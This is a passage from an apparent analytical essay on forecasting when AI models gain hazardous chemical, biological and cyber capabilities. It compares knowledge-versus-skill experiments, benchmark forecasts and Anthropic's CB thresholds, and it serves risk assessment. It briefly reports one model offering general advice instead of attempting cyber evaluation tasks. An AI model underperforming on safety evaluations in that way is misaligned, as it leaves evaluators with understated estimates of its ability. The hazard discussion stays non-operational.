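The calculation can mislead if the hazardous test helped to build the factor. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, each model's leftover scores must add up to almost zero, so a model that is above its expected score on one test has to be below it on others. The average correlation between the leftover scores then comes out close to −0.25 even if they are pure noise. Krakauer's five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so the average correlation of −0.24 that he takes as a sign that models trade one ability against another could be produced by noise alone. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem for WMDP by leaving it out of the factor.

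Zhu used a different check that would also work for hazardous tests. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, first with a single average and then with three factors. On the four benchmarks of paid work, the single average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with simple linear methods and worse with decision-tree methods. If several factors clearly predicted WMDP scores better than one, a forecaster would need a profile of a model's abilities as well as its general score.

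#### A model specialised in code

Testing a model with an unusual training mixture can show whether skill in one area carries over to another. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and specialises in writing and reasoning about code. Meta describes it as competitive with larger models on software engineering benchmarks. Before releasing the weights, Meta compared the model's hazardous capabilities with those of three other open models.

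On the chemistry and biology tests, which included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the Code World Model did about as well as the other models or worse. Its strength in code evidently did not come with exceptional skill in virology. On the practical cyber challenges, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes and needed to succeed only once.

| Model | WMDP cyber questions | Cybench hacking challenges (of 40) | Meta's exploit challenges (of 12) |
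|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 2 |

Llama 4 Maverick, a general model, scored highest on cybersecurity knowledge but solved the fewest Cybench challenges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score and solved the most. This pattern would be expected if cyber knowledge and the ability to use it were partly separate. However, the models' Cybench results differ by only a few challenges, and gpt-oss-120b's score may understate its ability because it sometimes offered general advice instead of attempting the task.

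The virology result also has more than one possible explanation. The Code World Model may have learned less biology because its developers concentrated on code, or because it is smaller than the models Meta compared it with and has less room for facts. Testing a general model of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute, would help separate these explanations. If that model matched the Code World Model in virology but did much worse at coding, the specialised training would have improved coding skill without changing how much the model knew about viruses.

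## How to separate knowledge from skill

Correlations across many models cannot show how much of a given task depends on rare facts and how much on general skill. Filtering the training data gives better evidence, but it requires training a new model for every comparison. Researchers have also sorted test questions by what they require, given missing facts to weaker and stronger reasoners, and altered the weights of trained models. It is not obvious what a percentage such as "60% facts" would mean, though people would like these experiments to yield one.

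### What a percentage share would mean

Suppose a task has 12 steps and fails if any step fails. Two steps each need a rare fact, and the model succeeds at each of these with probability $k$. The other ten need general skill, and the model succeeds at each with probability $g$. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P = k^2 \times g^{10}$$

The table shows this chance for a model that starts with $k = 0.5$ and $g = 0.9$ and then improves in $k$, $g$, or both.

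| | Weaker reasoner ($g = 0.9$) | Stronger reasoner ($g = 0.97$) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer facts ($k = 0.5$) | 8.7% | 18.4% |
| More facts ($k = 0.9$) | 28.2% | 59.7% |

Better skill alone adds 9.7 percentage points, and more facts alone add 19.5. Together they add 51.0, far more than the sum of 29.2, because the two effects multiply.

This means the 51-point gain can't be split between facts and skill in a unique way. The facts add 19.5 points, or 38% of the gain, if they improve first, but 41.3 points, or 81%, if skill improves first.

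Logarithms solve this problem by turning the multiplication into addition:

$$\ln\frac{0.597}{0.087} \approx 2\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 10\ln\frac{0.97}{0.9} \approx 1.176 + 0.749$$

On this scale, facts account for about 61% of the improvement and skill for 39%, whichever comes first.

But the 61% depends on which two models are compared, so it doesn't describe the task itself. If the better model had reached only $k = 0.6$, the facts' share would have been 33%. The share of the remaining shortfall due to missing facts can also change. Measured in logarithms, missing facts account for 57% of the first model's shortfall from certain success, but only 41% of the better model's.

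### Sorting the questions

The easiest way to estimate knowledge and skill separately is to label each test question as mainly recall or mainly reasoning, then compare a model's scores on the two groups. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks. One of its recall questions asks which type of movement is most associated with a particular sports injury. A typical reasoning question describes a patient's history and symptoms and asks for the diagnosis.

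To label so many questions, they built a classifier from PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. They trained it on a benchmark that experts had already labelled. On 100 held-out questions, half of each kind, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time. A medical expert who labelled the same questions agreed with the original labels 79% of the time, so even specialists disagree on about one question in five.

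The classifier labelled 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. The share ranged from about 4% on PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, to 98% on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases. The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. MedMCQA, which is mostly factual, supplies a third of the questions, and without it the reasoning share would be 45%. Labelling errors could also inflate the figure, since a classifier that mislabels 19% of each kind of question would turn a true share of 22% into about 33%.

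MedQA was classified as 65% reasoning-heavy. It followed Ren and colleagues' general capability factor more closely than any other benchmark did, so the factor may depend less on medical knowledge than MedQA's subject suggests.

| Model | Recall-heavy questions | Reasoning-heavy questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
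| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8 billion parameters) | 56.9% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 48.4% | 36.0% |

All five models scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions, but weak reasoning may not be the cause. Those questions are also much longer, and a rule based only on word count matched the expert labels 72% of the time. The models might just have trouble with long questions, or the reasoning-heavy questions might involve rarer diseases.

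Differences between models are more informative. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason at length before answering, and it beat GPT-4o by 4 points on recall and 10 on reasoning. The labels therefore seem to reflect a real distinction between recall and reasoning.

Other results from the same study again make knowledge and skill harder to separate. Asking Llama to think step by step raised its recall score by 8.5 points and its reasoning score by only 4.7. When Thapa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama on 7,627 difficult reasoning-heavy questions, its recall score rose by 3.1 points and its reasoning score by 1.9. Training on the same number of difficult recall-heavy questions had almost the same effect. Recall may have improved partly because written reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues found.

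The deeper problem, as with the virology troubleshooting tests, is that the label belongs to the question, while the mix of recall and reasoning depends on who is answering. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, make a similar criticism of classifiers like this one. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built WMDP.)

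### The two-by-two test

Researchers can turn the four cells in the table of the 12-step task into an experiment by giving a weaker and a stronger reasoner the same test, closed-book and then open-book. If missing facts were the only obstacle, the two models would do equally well on the open-book test. Supplying facts would help neither model if weak reasoning were the only obstacle.

Li, Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test on questions from ten public science benchmarks. The weaker reasoners were ordinary Qwen and Llama models, and the stronger ones were the same models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 37.1% to 42.8% and Llama's from 31.3% to 38.6%. To supply facts, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 extract the separate pieces of knowledge from a model's written reasoning on each question, then put them in the prompt.

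Ordinary models that were given the facts in the prompt could outperform fine-tuned models that were not by 10% or more. When both had the same facts, the fine-tuned models still did better, so skill mattered too. Missing or unretrieved knowledge was therefore a major obstacle on these science questions. This counts against the premise that models aren't limited by their knowledge of rare facts, at least for small models that cannot look anything up.

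Facts taken from a fine-tuned model's reasoning helped the ordinary model even when it already knew them. It had not applied them to the question, and a list of exactly the right facts is a strong hint about the solution. In the two-by-two table, the gain from such a list counts as an effect of facts, though the model was missing the ability to see which facts were relevant.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tested models on decisions that depend on four facts in a record of earlier events. One model chose correctly 79% of the time from the record alone. In 232 of its 250 errors, it had read all four facts correctly. Listing those facts after the record raised its accuracy to 96%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text lowered it to 76%, so the extra length did not cause the improvement. A forecaster who saw only the rise from 79% to 96% would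 wrongly conclude that the model had been short of information.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses a control that helps separate knowledge from skill. The researchers collect the facts that a model mentions while reasoning, then turn its reasoning off and give it those facts. If the model now answers correctly, its reasoning had mostly served to retrieve facts. If it still fails, the reasoning had done something more.

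Supplying facts can also change how a model reasons. *IRB* (2026), which presents a method for generating tests of factual accuracy, found that models write less reasoning when they have documents to rely on. The gap between open-book and closed-book scores then understates the value of the facts, because the model reasoned less when it had them. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that small models more often lack the knowledge they need, and also make poorer use of relevant information when they get it. An estimate of the value of facts from a small model may therefore be too low for a large one.

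#### Separating missing facts from poor searching

Users rarely give a model a clean list of facts, so ByteDance's *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) divides the open-book side of the test into stages. Each model sees a question based on a recent theoretical paper in four ways: alone, with a list of the concepts needed to solve it, with documents that contain those concepts, and with those documents plus irrelevant ones on the same topic. The gap between the question alone and the list of concepts measures missing knowledge. A drop from the list to the documents measures difficulty in extracting the concepts, and a further drop when the irrelevant documents are added measures distraction. Some models did worse with all the documents, including the irrelevant ones, than with none.

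The size of the knowledge gap is less informative, because the question writers selected for it. They kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts and solved it at least once with them. They also required at least one failure with the concepts, which guaranteed that some difficulty would remain. The test is good for comparing models but cannot show how often solving a real scientific problem depends on a missing fact.

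Selecting questions that a model got wrong creates a similar problem. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025), a model retried exam questions it had answered incorrectly, after being given the knowledge it had left out or misapplied. Where it had misapplied knowledge, it got 66.2% right on the retry, but it would probably have got some of those right on a second attempt without help. About a third stayed wrong even with the knowledge supplied.

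### Changing the weights

If recall and reasoning use different parts of a model, researchers should be able to damage one and leave the other intact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

The researchers used loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises as its weights move in a particular direction. Some directions matter for almost every text, so moving along them raises the average loss quickly. If the model uses a direction only to recite one memorised passage, moving along it sharply raises the loss on that passage but barely changes the average. The researchers split the weights of three later layers into components, ranked these by their average curvature, and removed the lowest-ranked ones.

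| Task | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few points on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives.

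The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss, so average loss rose by about 0.18 nats. Logical reasoning hardly changed, so a noticeable part of average loss can depend on something other than this kind of general skill. However, this result came from cutting out components, which is not how models are trained. In the ordinary training runs that Du and colleagues studied, recall and reasoning improved together.

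Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division into facts and skill. Most people would call it a skill, but the edit damaged it more than closed-book recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised components that few other tasks use.

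The method therefore seems to separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. This roughly matches the split between general skill and rare facts, but the method could group a specialised technique with the facts. The researchers also expect further training to restore some of the memorised text, so the edit may hide knowledge rather than erase it.

#### A less selective change

Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, kept every component but changed its strength. Each weight matrix amplifies some patterns in its input more than others, and numbers known as singular values measure by how much. If $\bar\sigma$ is the geometric mean of a matrix's singular values, the researchers replaced each value $\sigma_i$ with

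$$\sigma_i' = \bar\sigma\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\bar\sigma}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

A positive $\alpha$ exaggerates the differences between the values. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a value four times the mean becomes about 5.3 times the mean. A negative $\alpha$ evens the values out.

They tested five Llama and Qwen models on 118 sets of questions. A language model had estimated how much each set depended on factual knowledge, language understanding and deduction. Large positive changes hurt language understanding and deduction most consistently, while moderate negative changes sometimes improved factual scores. But the pattern varied between models. At $\alpha = -0.2$, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost about as much factual knowledge as language understanding.

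These results are weaker evidence of a clean division between knowledge and skill. The three abilities explained 82% of the variation in score changes on one group of tests, MMLU-Pro, but only 26% across all 118 sets, so most of the variation across the full collection had other causes. The study also relies on labels for the questions, so it has the same main weakness as sorting them.

### What resists the division

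The formula $k^2 \times g^{10}$ assumes that every step needs either a fact or a skill, but many steps need both, and no experiment can easily separate the two. For example, someone can recite the rules of long division and still be unable to divide. Similarly, some models in the ByteDance test named the right concepts but failed to apply them as procedures.

Some steps in troubleshooting can be counted as either knowledge or reasoning. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested seven models on finding the cause of a malfunction from experimental results. When the researchers stated what each possible cause would predict, the models picked the right explanation from a full experimental record 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. Predicting what a fault would do to a living system requires both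 knowing how the system works and reasoning from that knowledge. The researchers' predictions could therefore be counted as missing facts, which would mean the models lacked knowledge, or as reasoning done for the models, which would mean they lacked reasoning skill. A laboratory task would also need a separate term for the hands-on skill of the person doing the work.

Steps are often not independent either. In the 12-step task, suppose both rare facts come from the same paper, so a model knows both or neither. The chance of knowing both is then 0.5 rather than 0.25, and the first model finishes 17.4% of its attempts instead of 8.7%. Raising $k$ to 0.9 multiplies the success rate by 1.8 instead of 3.24. The facts' share of the total improvement falls from 61% to 44%, even though the chance of knowing each fact is the same as when the steps were independent.

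The formula also ends an attempt at the first mistake, whereas a capable model may notice the mistake and try again. If it notices a share $s$ of its failed skill steps and retries each of those once, its success rate per step becomes

$$g' = g + (1-g)\,s\,g$$

With $g = 0.9$ and $s = 0.8$, this gives 0.972. Noticing four in five mistakes therefore helps slightly more than improving from 0.9 to 0.97, even though the model is right the first time no more often than before.

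Models differ widely in how well they recover from a wrong first guess. Thapa and colleagues started each model's answer with a tentative wrong guess and let the model continue. o4-mini's overall accuracy went from 74.4% to 74.3%, while that of MedReason, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Training can make this drop much smaller. A Llama model fine-tuned on medical reasoning fell from 56.1% to 45.3% in this test. When the researchers added wrong first guesses to about a quarter of the training examples, accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.8%.

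A model can sometimes make up for a missing fact too, if it notices the gap and has a search tool. Suppose the model in the 12-step task knows each rare fact half the time and finds it in 80% of the remaining cases. Its success rate on those steps rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is exactly the improvement attributed to facts in the logarithm calculation. But the model has learned no new facts, so the whole 61% comes from being better at noticing what it doesn't know and looking it up.

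## What a forecast should target

A forecaster has to decide what to predict before asking when models will become dangerous. They could predict general capability and work out what score it implies on a test of dangerous skills. They could also predict which rare facts models will know, how often models will complete whole tasks, or when the constraint that most limits an attacker will ease. Each target requires different data, and forecasts of each can go wrong in different ways.

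| Target | Data needed | When a warning can come | How the forecast fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, converted to a hazardous test score | Ordinary scores for many models, and hazardous scores for some | A year or more before a model exists | Progress speeds up, or hazardous skill stops following general capability |
| Rare facts | Safe questions about the facts, and ideally the training text | Before training, if the developer searches the text | A search tool supplies the facts, or nobody thought to ask about the one that matters |
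| Success on whole tasks | Long tests or trials, with human results for comparison | Mostly after training | The test leaves out real obstacles, or models reach its ceiling |
| The binding constraint | Evidence about models, people and materials | At any time, but with great uncertainty | The forecaster picks the wrong constraint, or a different one takes over |

### Converting general capability into a test score

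Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and a slope $\alpha$ that sets how steeply scores rise:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha\,(C - D))$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

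The formula is least reliable for hard new tests, which matter most for a new danger. Suppose a hazardous test has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.0. A model with a capability of 2.0 would score 1.8%. If the difficulty were really 2.8, the model would score 3.9%, a difference of less than one question on a 40-question test. But a model with a capability of 3.0 would score 50% if the difficulty were 3.0 and 69% if it were 2.8. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models are still on the flat part of the curve. Forecasts for such tests will therefore tend to predict dates that are too late.

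Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, checked how well six methods would have predicted past results. They fitted each method to older models and compared its predictions for newer ones with the real scores, using 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. Two of the methods went straight from a model's release date or training compute to its score. The other four took two steps. They used a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, $z$, and then an S-shaped curve to turn it into a score:

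$$z = ct + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $t$ is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. For $z$, Pimpale and colleagues tried the general capability factor and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Predicting the general factor from release date, and then a score from that factor, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for the best models of their time. Using Elo ratings in place of the general factor gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting a score directly from release date gave 12.5. The intermediate step seems to help, although there were few such models to test it on.

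#### A rough test of average loss

The same experiments indirectly show how well average loss predicts scores. Developers often train small models on more text than is efficient, so Pimpale and colleagues adjusted each model's training compute. They used a published formula to estimate the model's average loss from its size and the amount of training text, then calculated the least compute that could reach that loss. Adjusted compute therefore ranks models in the same order as estimated loss.

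Predicting scores from one measure at a time gave typical errors of 6.8 percentage points with the general factor, 8.0 with Elo ratings, 10.2 with adjusted compute and 14.6 with release date. Adjusted compute, which serves here as an estimate of loss, predicted scores better than release date but worse than the general factor, which summarizes scores on other tests. Measured loss could do better or worse than this estimate, which ignores the kind of text each model was trained on.

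#### The Cybench forecast

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that Meta also used, by predicting Elo rating from release date and then score from Elo rating. Developers rarely publish the training compute of leading models, but almost all of those models have an Elo rating. The team made one forecast from models running with simple supporting software, and another that also included the best published results.

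In February 2025, researchers predicted that the best models would solve 55% of the challenges in January 2026 with simple software and 66% with better software. Their central estimate for reaching 90% with better software was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Models got there much sooner. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 challenges. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed the other five, it would have solved about 78%, well above the forecast for January 2026. Opus 4.6 would have reached 90% by solving just one of the five, ten months before the central estimate and two months before the interval began. AI World describes the Opus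 4.6 result as success within 30 attempts, which is an easier standard, but the Opus 4.5 score alone beat the January forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it didn't account for models that use more inference compute for reasoning. Their checks on past data also covered periods as short as two months, while the forecast covered almost a year.

It is unclear which of the two steps failed. If Elo ratings rose faster than the straight line predicted, general capability grew faster than expected. If the ratings stayed close to the line, models became better at hacking than their general capability implied, perhaps because of post-training on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster could find out by putting the newer models' Elo ratings into the second formula, after adjusting for any change in the rating scale. This matters for the counterargument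 because only the first explanation fits the idea that dangerous skill follows general skill.

This kind of forecast also stops being useful once models score about as high as the test allows, which Epoch AI suspects has happened on CyberGym.

### Predicting which facts a model will know

Rare facts are the only one of the four targets that a developer can partly check before training, by searching the training text. The developer also has to consider the model's size, because Gu and colleagues found, using invented biographies, that a larger model can learn a fact from fewer documents.

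Testing a model's knowledge of such facts takes little compute, so a developer can repeat the test throughout training. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed 29 models' answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. A small share of the questions provided most of the information that distinguished the models, so a much shorter test could rank them in nearly the same order. But a question that helps rank models may be unrelated to the detail an attacker needs.

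The main weakness of targeting specific facts is that the forecaster has to know in advance which ones matter, and the most important ones may be unpublished or too dangerous to put in a test. A forecast can also correctly predict what a filtered model knows but underestimate the danger if a user connects the model to a search engine.

### Predicting success on tests and on whole tasks

Two surveys about biology show how much the choice of target matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of them expected models to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Most forecasts were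 at least five years too late, a far bigger error than in the Cybench forecast.

In its second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices, and they made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many would succeed. Their median forecast for the group with models was 27%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because four successes among the group's 77 participants is hard to reconcile with a true rate much above 13%. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters.

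Forecasters underestimated results on a virology test and overestimated results in virology-related laboratory work. The test measures only the model, whereas success in the laboratory also depended on the novices' hands-on skill and on whether they noticed bad advice. A forecast that treated "biological capability" as a single quantity would have been badly wrong about either the test or the laboratory work.

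The two surveys also raise doubts about how to infer a level of risk from a test score. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the virologists. The second survey took place after o3 had matched them, but its median forecast for a similar event was also 0.3%. The surveys asked different people and used slightly different definitions. Still, the second group either did not know about o3's result or did not think it raised the risk fivefold.

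After learning the trial's result, respondents to the second survey expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may now be too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice improved into 2026.

Performance on whole tasks is easier to forecast where researchers can test many models on tasks of different lengths. Ho and colleagues found that general capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Using simple extrapolation, they projected a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But such trends can change quickly, as AISI's estimates for cyber tasks did.

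### Predicting the binding constraint

Forecasting the binding constraint means starting from the harm and working backwards to whatever now prevents it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, the constraint is the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI systems raise the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make one by 10 percentage points and also produce significant results in a study of operational risk.

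Of the four approaches, only this one connects capability to harm. It also needs the most guesswork, because there are few historical cases and the author had to rely partly on expert judgement. The author acknowledges that the uncertainty is high.

Such forecasts are also hard to score. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* predicted that by late 2025 models would be able to help novices acquire and deploy biological weapons. Nobody can say with confidence whether that came true, because the laboratory trial tested only part of what an attacker would have to do.

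The constraint on attackers can also change, sometimes on purpose. In the institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If those experts are right, scarce materials could limit attackers even after knowledge and skill no longer did, and a forecaster who considered only the models' abilities would overestimate the danger.

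### Four combinations of facts and skill

The best target depends on whether the facts are available and how much general skill the model has. In an example with invented numbers, a task requires one fact and one piece of reasoning, and the chance of success is the chance of having the fact times the chance of reasoning correctly. The model has a public fact 95% of the time, from memory or a search, and a scarce fact 2% of the time. It reasons correctly 10% of the time with low skill and 90% of the time with high skill.

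| | Low general skill | High general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| Scarce facts | 0.2% | 1.8% |

When the facts are public and skill is low, almost all the possible improvement comes from better reasoning. Molecular cloning in the laboratory trial was probably such a case, because participants had the DNA sequences and the models still chose the wrong fragments. In these cases a forecaster should track general skill, and average loss can help as long as developers keep using similar training text and post-training.

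When the relevant facts are public and the model is highly skilled, the model's ability is no longer the main limit on an attacker. The best current models are close to this point on AISI's simulated networks, because the weaknesses in those networks are common and well documented. A real attacker would still face active defenders, and in biology would still need materials and hands-on skill. Further gains in general capability would add little, so the forecast should target those outside obstacles.

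Scarce facts make both weak and strong models look safe. At the success rates in the bottom row, either model would usually succeed at most once in 50 attempts, so a forecaster could easily mistake one for the other. If someone published the missing fact or gave the models access to a database containing it, the weaker model's success rate would rise to 9.5% and the stronger one's to 85.5%. Neither model's average loss would change, because its weights would stay the same.

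When a dangerous skill depends on scarce facts, a forecaster should therefore predict whether the model will have access to them. That depends partly on whether the developer plans to loosen its filter, whether users can add training data, and which databases the model can search. These conditions can change in a day, so extrapolating from past scores does little to predict them. An open-book test on the filtered model, like the one EleutherAI ran, would show how much more dangerous such a change could make the model.

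Forecasters have the least evidence when a model lacks both the facts and the skill for a task. Improving either one alone barely raises the model's success rate, so tests of the whole task can show almost no progress for years while general skill rises steadily. Testing facts and skill separately would reveal this improvement.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which depend on facts and skill in different proportions. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel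 weapon.

For a known weapon, somebody has already solved the main scientific problems, but the user lacks the background to find and apply the solutions. A model can help by recalling, explaining and combining facts. This matches the reasons Anthropic gave in April for thinking Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, the model gave specific, actionable information and was good at combining knowledge from different fields.

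Anthropic's CB-1 tests mix facts with troubleshooting and planning. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22%. On two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it also considers general capability, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it already treats as having passed. The counterargument rests on the same inference from general capability, which Anthropic applies here to a threshold where most of the relevant facts already exist.

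Recall is not enough for a novel weapon, because no document contains the answer. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 and listed its weaknesses as a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration on technical questions, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. These are mainly failures of skill, but they concern judgement within a specialised field, which a general capability index may not track closely. Scarce facts probably also matter more for CB-2, because world-leading specialists know things they have never written down.

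One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that a model can replace some of this expertise. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan. The specialists' advantage was that they noticed small technical problems, including a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not pointed out. Five teams are too few to show how large that advantage is.

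In its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, as reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the current one refers to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but anyone predicting when it will declare that a model has crossed CB-2 is partly predicting how it will word and interpret the threshold.

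### Why not just test the task?

A sceptic could conclude from these misses that only direct tests are reliable, such as having a model try to take over a network in a simulation or having experts work with it on biology. These tests don't require assumptions about average loss or how general skill relates to dangerous skill.

Direct tests also have weaknesses, especially in biology, where testers have to use safe stand-ins for the real task. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers note that the evidence may come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave the model the lowest possible score for usefulness, while the other two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

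The reviewers also suspect that one of the automated tests, an RNA sequence design task, understates what the model can do. They estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources the model had. If so, a later user who uses more inference compute could get better results than Anthropic did.

The main reply to the sceptic is that direct tests come too late for some decisions. A direct test requires a trained model, and by then someone could steal its weights and the developer's own staff may be using it. Anthropic shortens the delay by testing several versions during training, but a developer deciding whether to start a training run, or how much security to build first, needs an estimate before any version exists. Tests involving people take even longer. By the time the results of the laboratory trial appeared in 2026, developers had already released better models.

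Forecasts and direct tests can also improve each other. A developer can use a rough forecast of general capability to decide when to recruit experts and prepare a trial, well before the model is ready. Each direct result then adds a point to the curve that links general capability to the hazardous task. The first result clearly above zero is especially useful because it helps show where the steep part of the curve begins.
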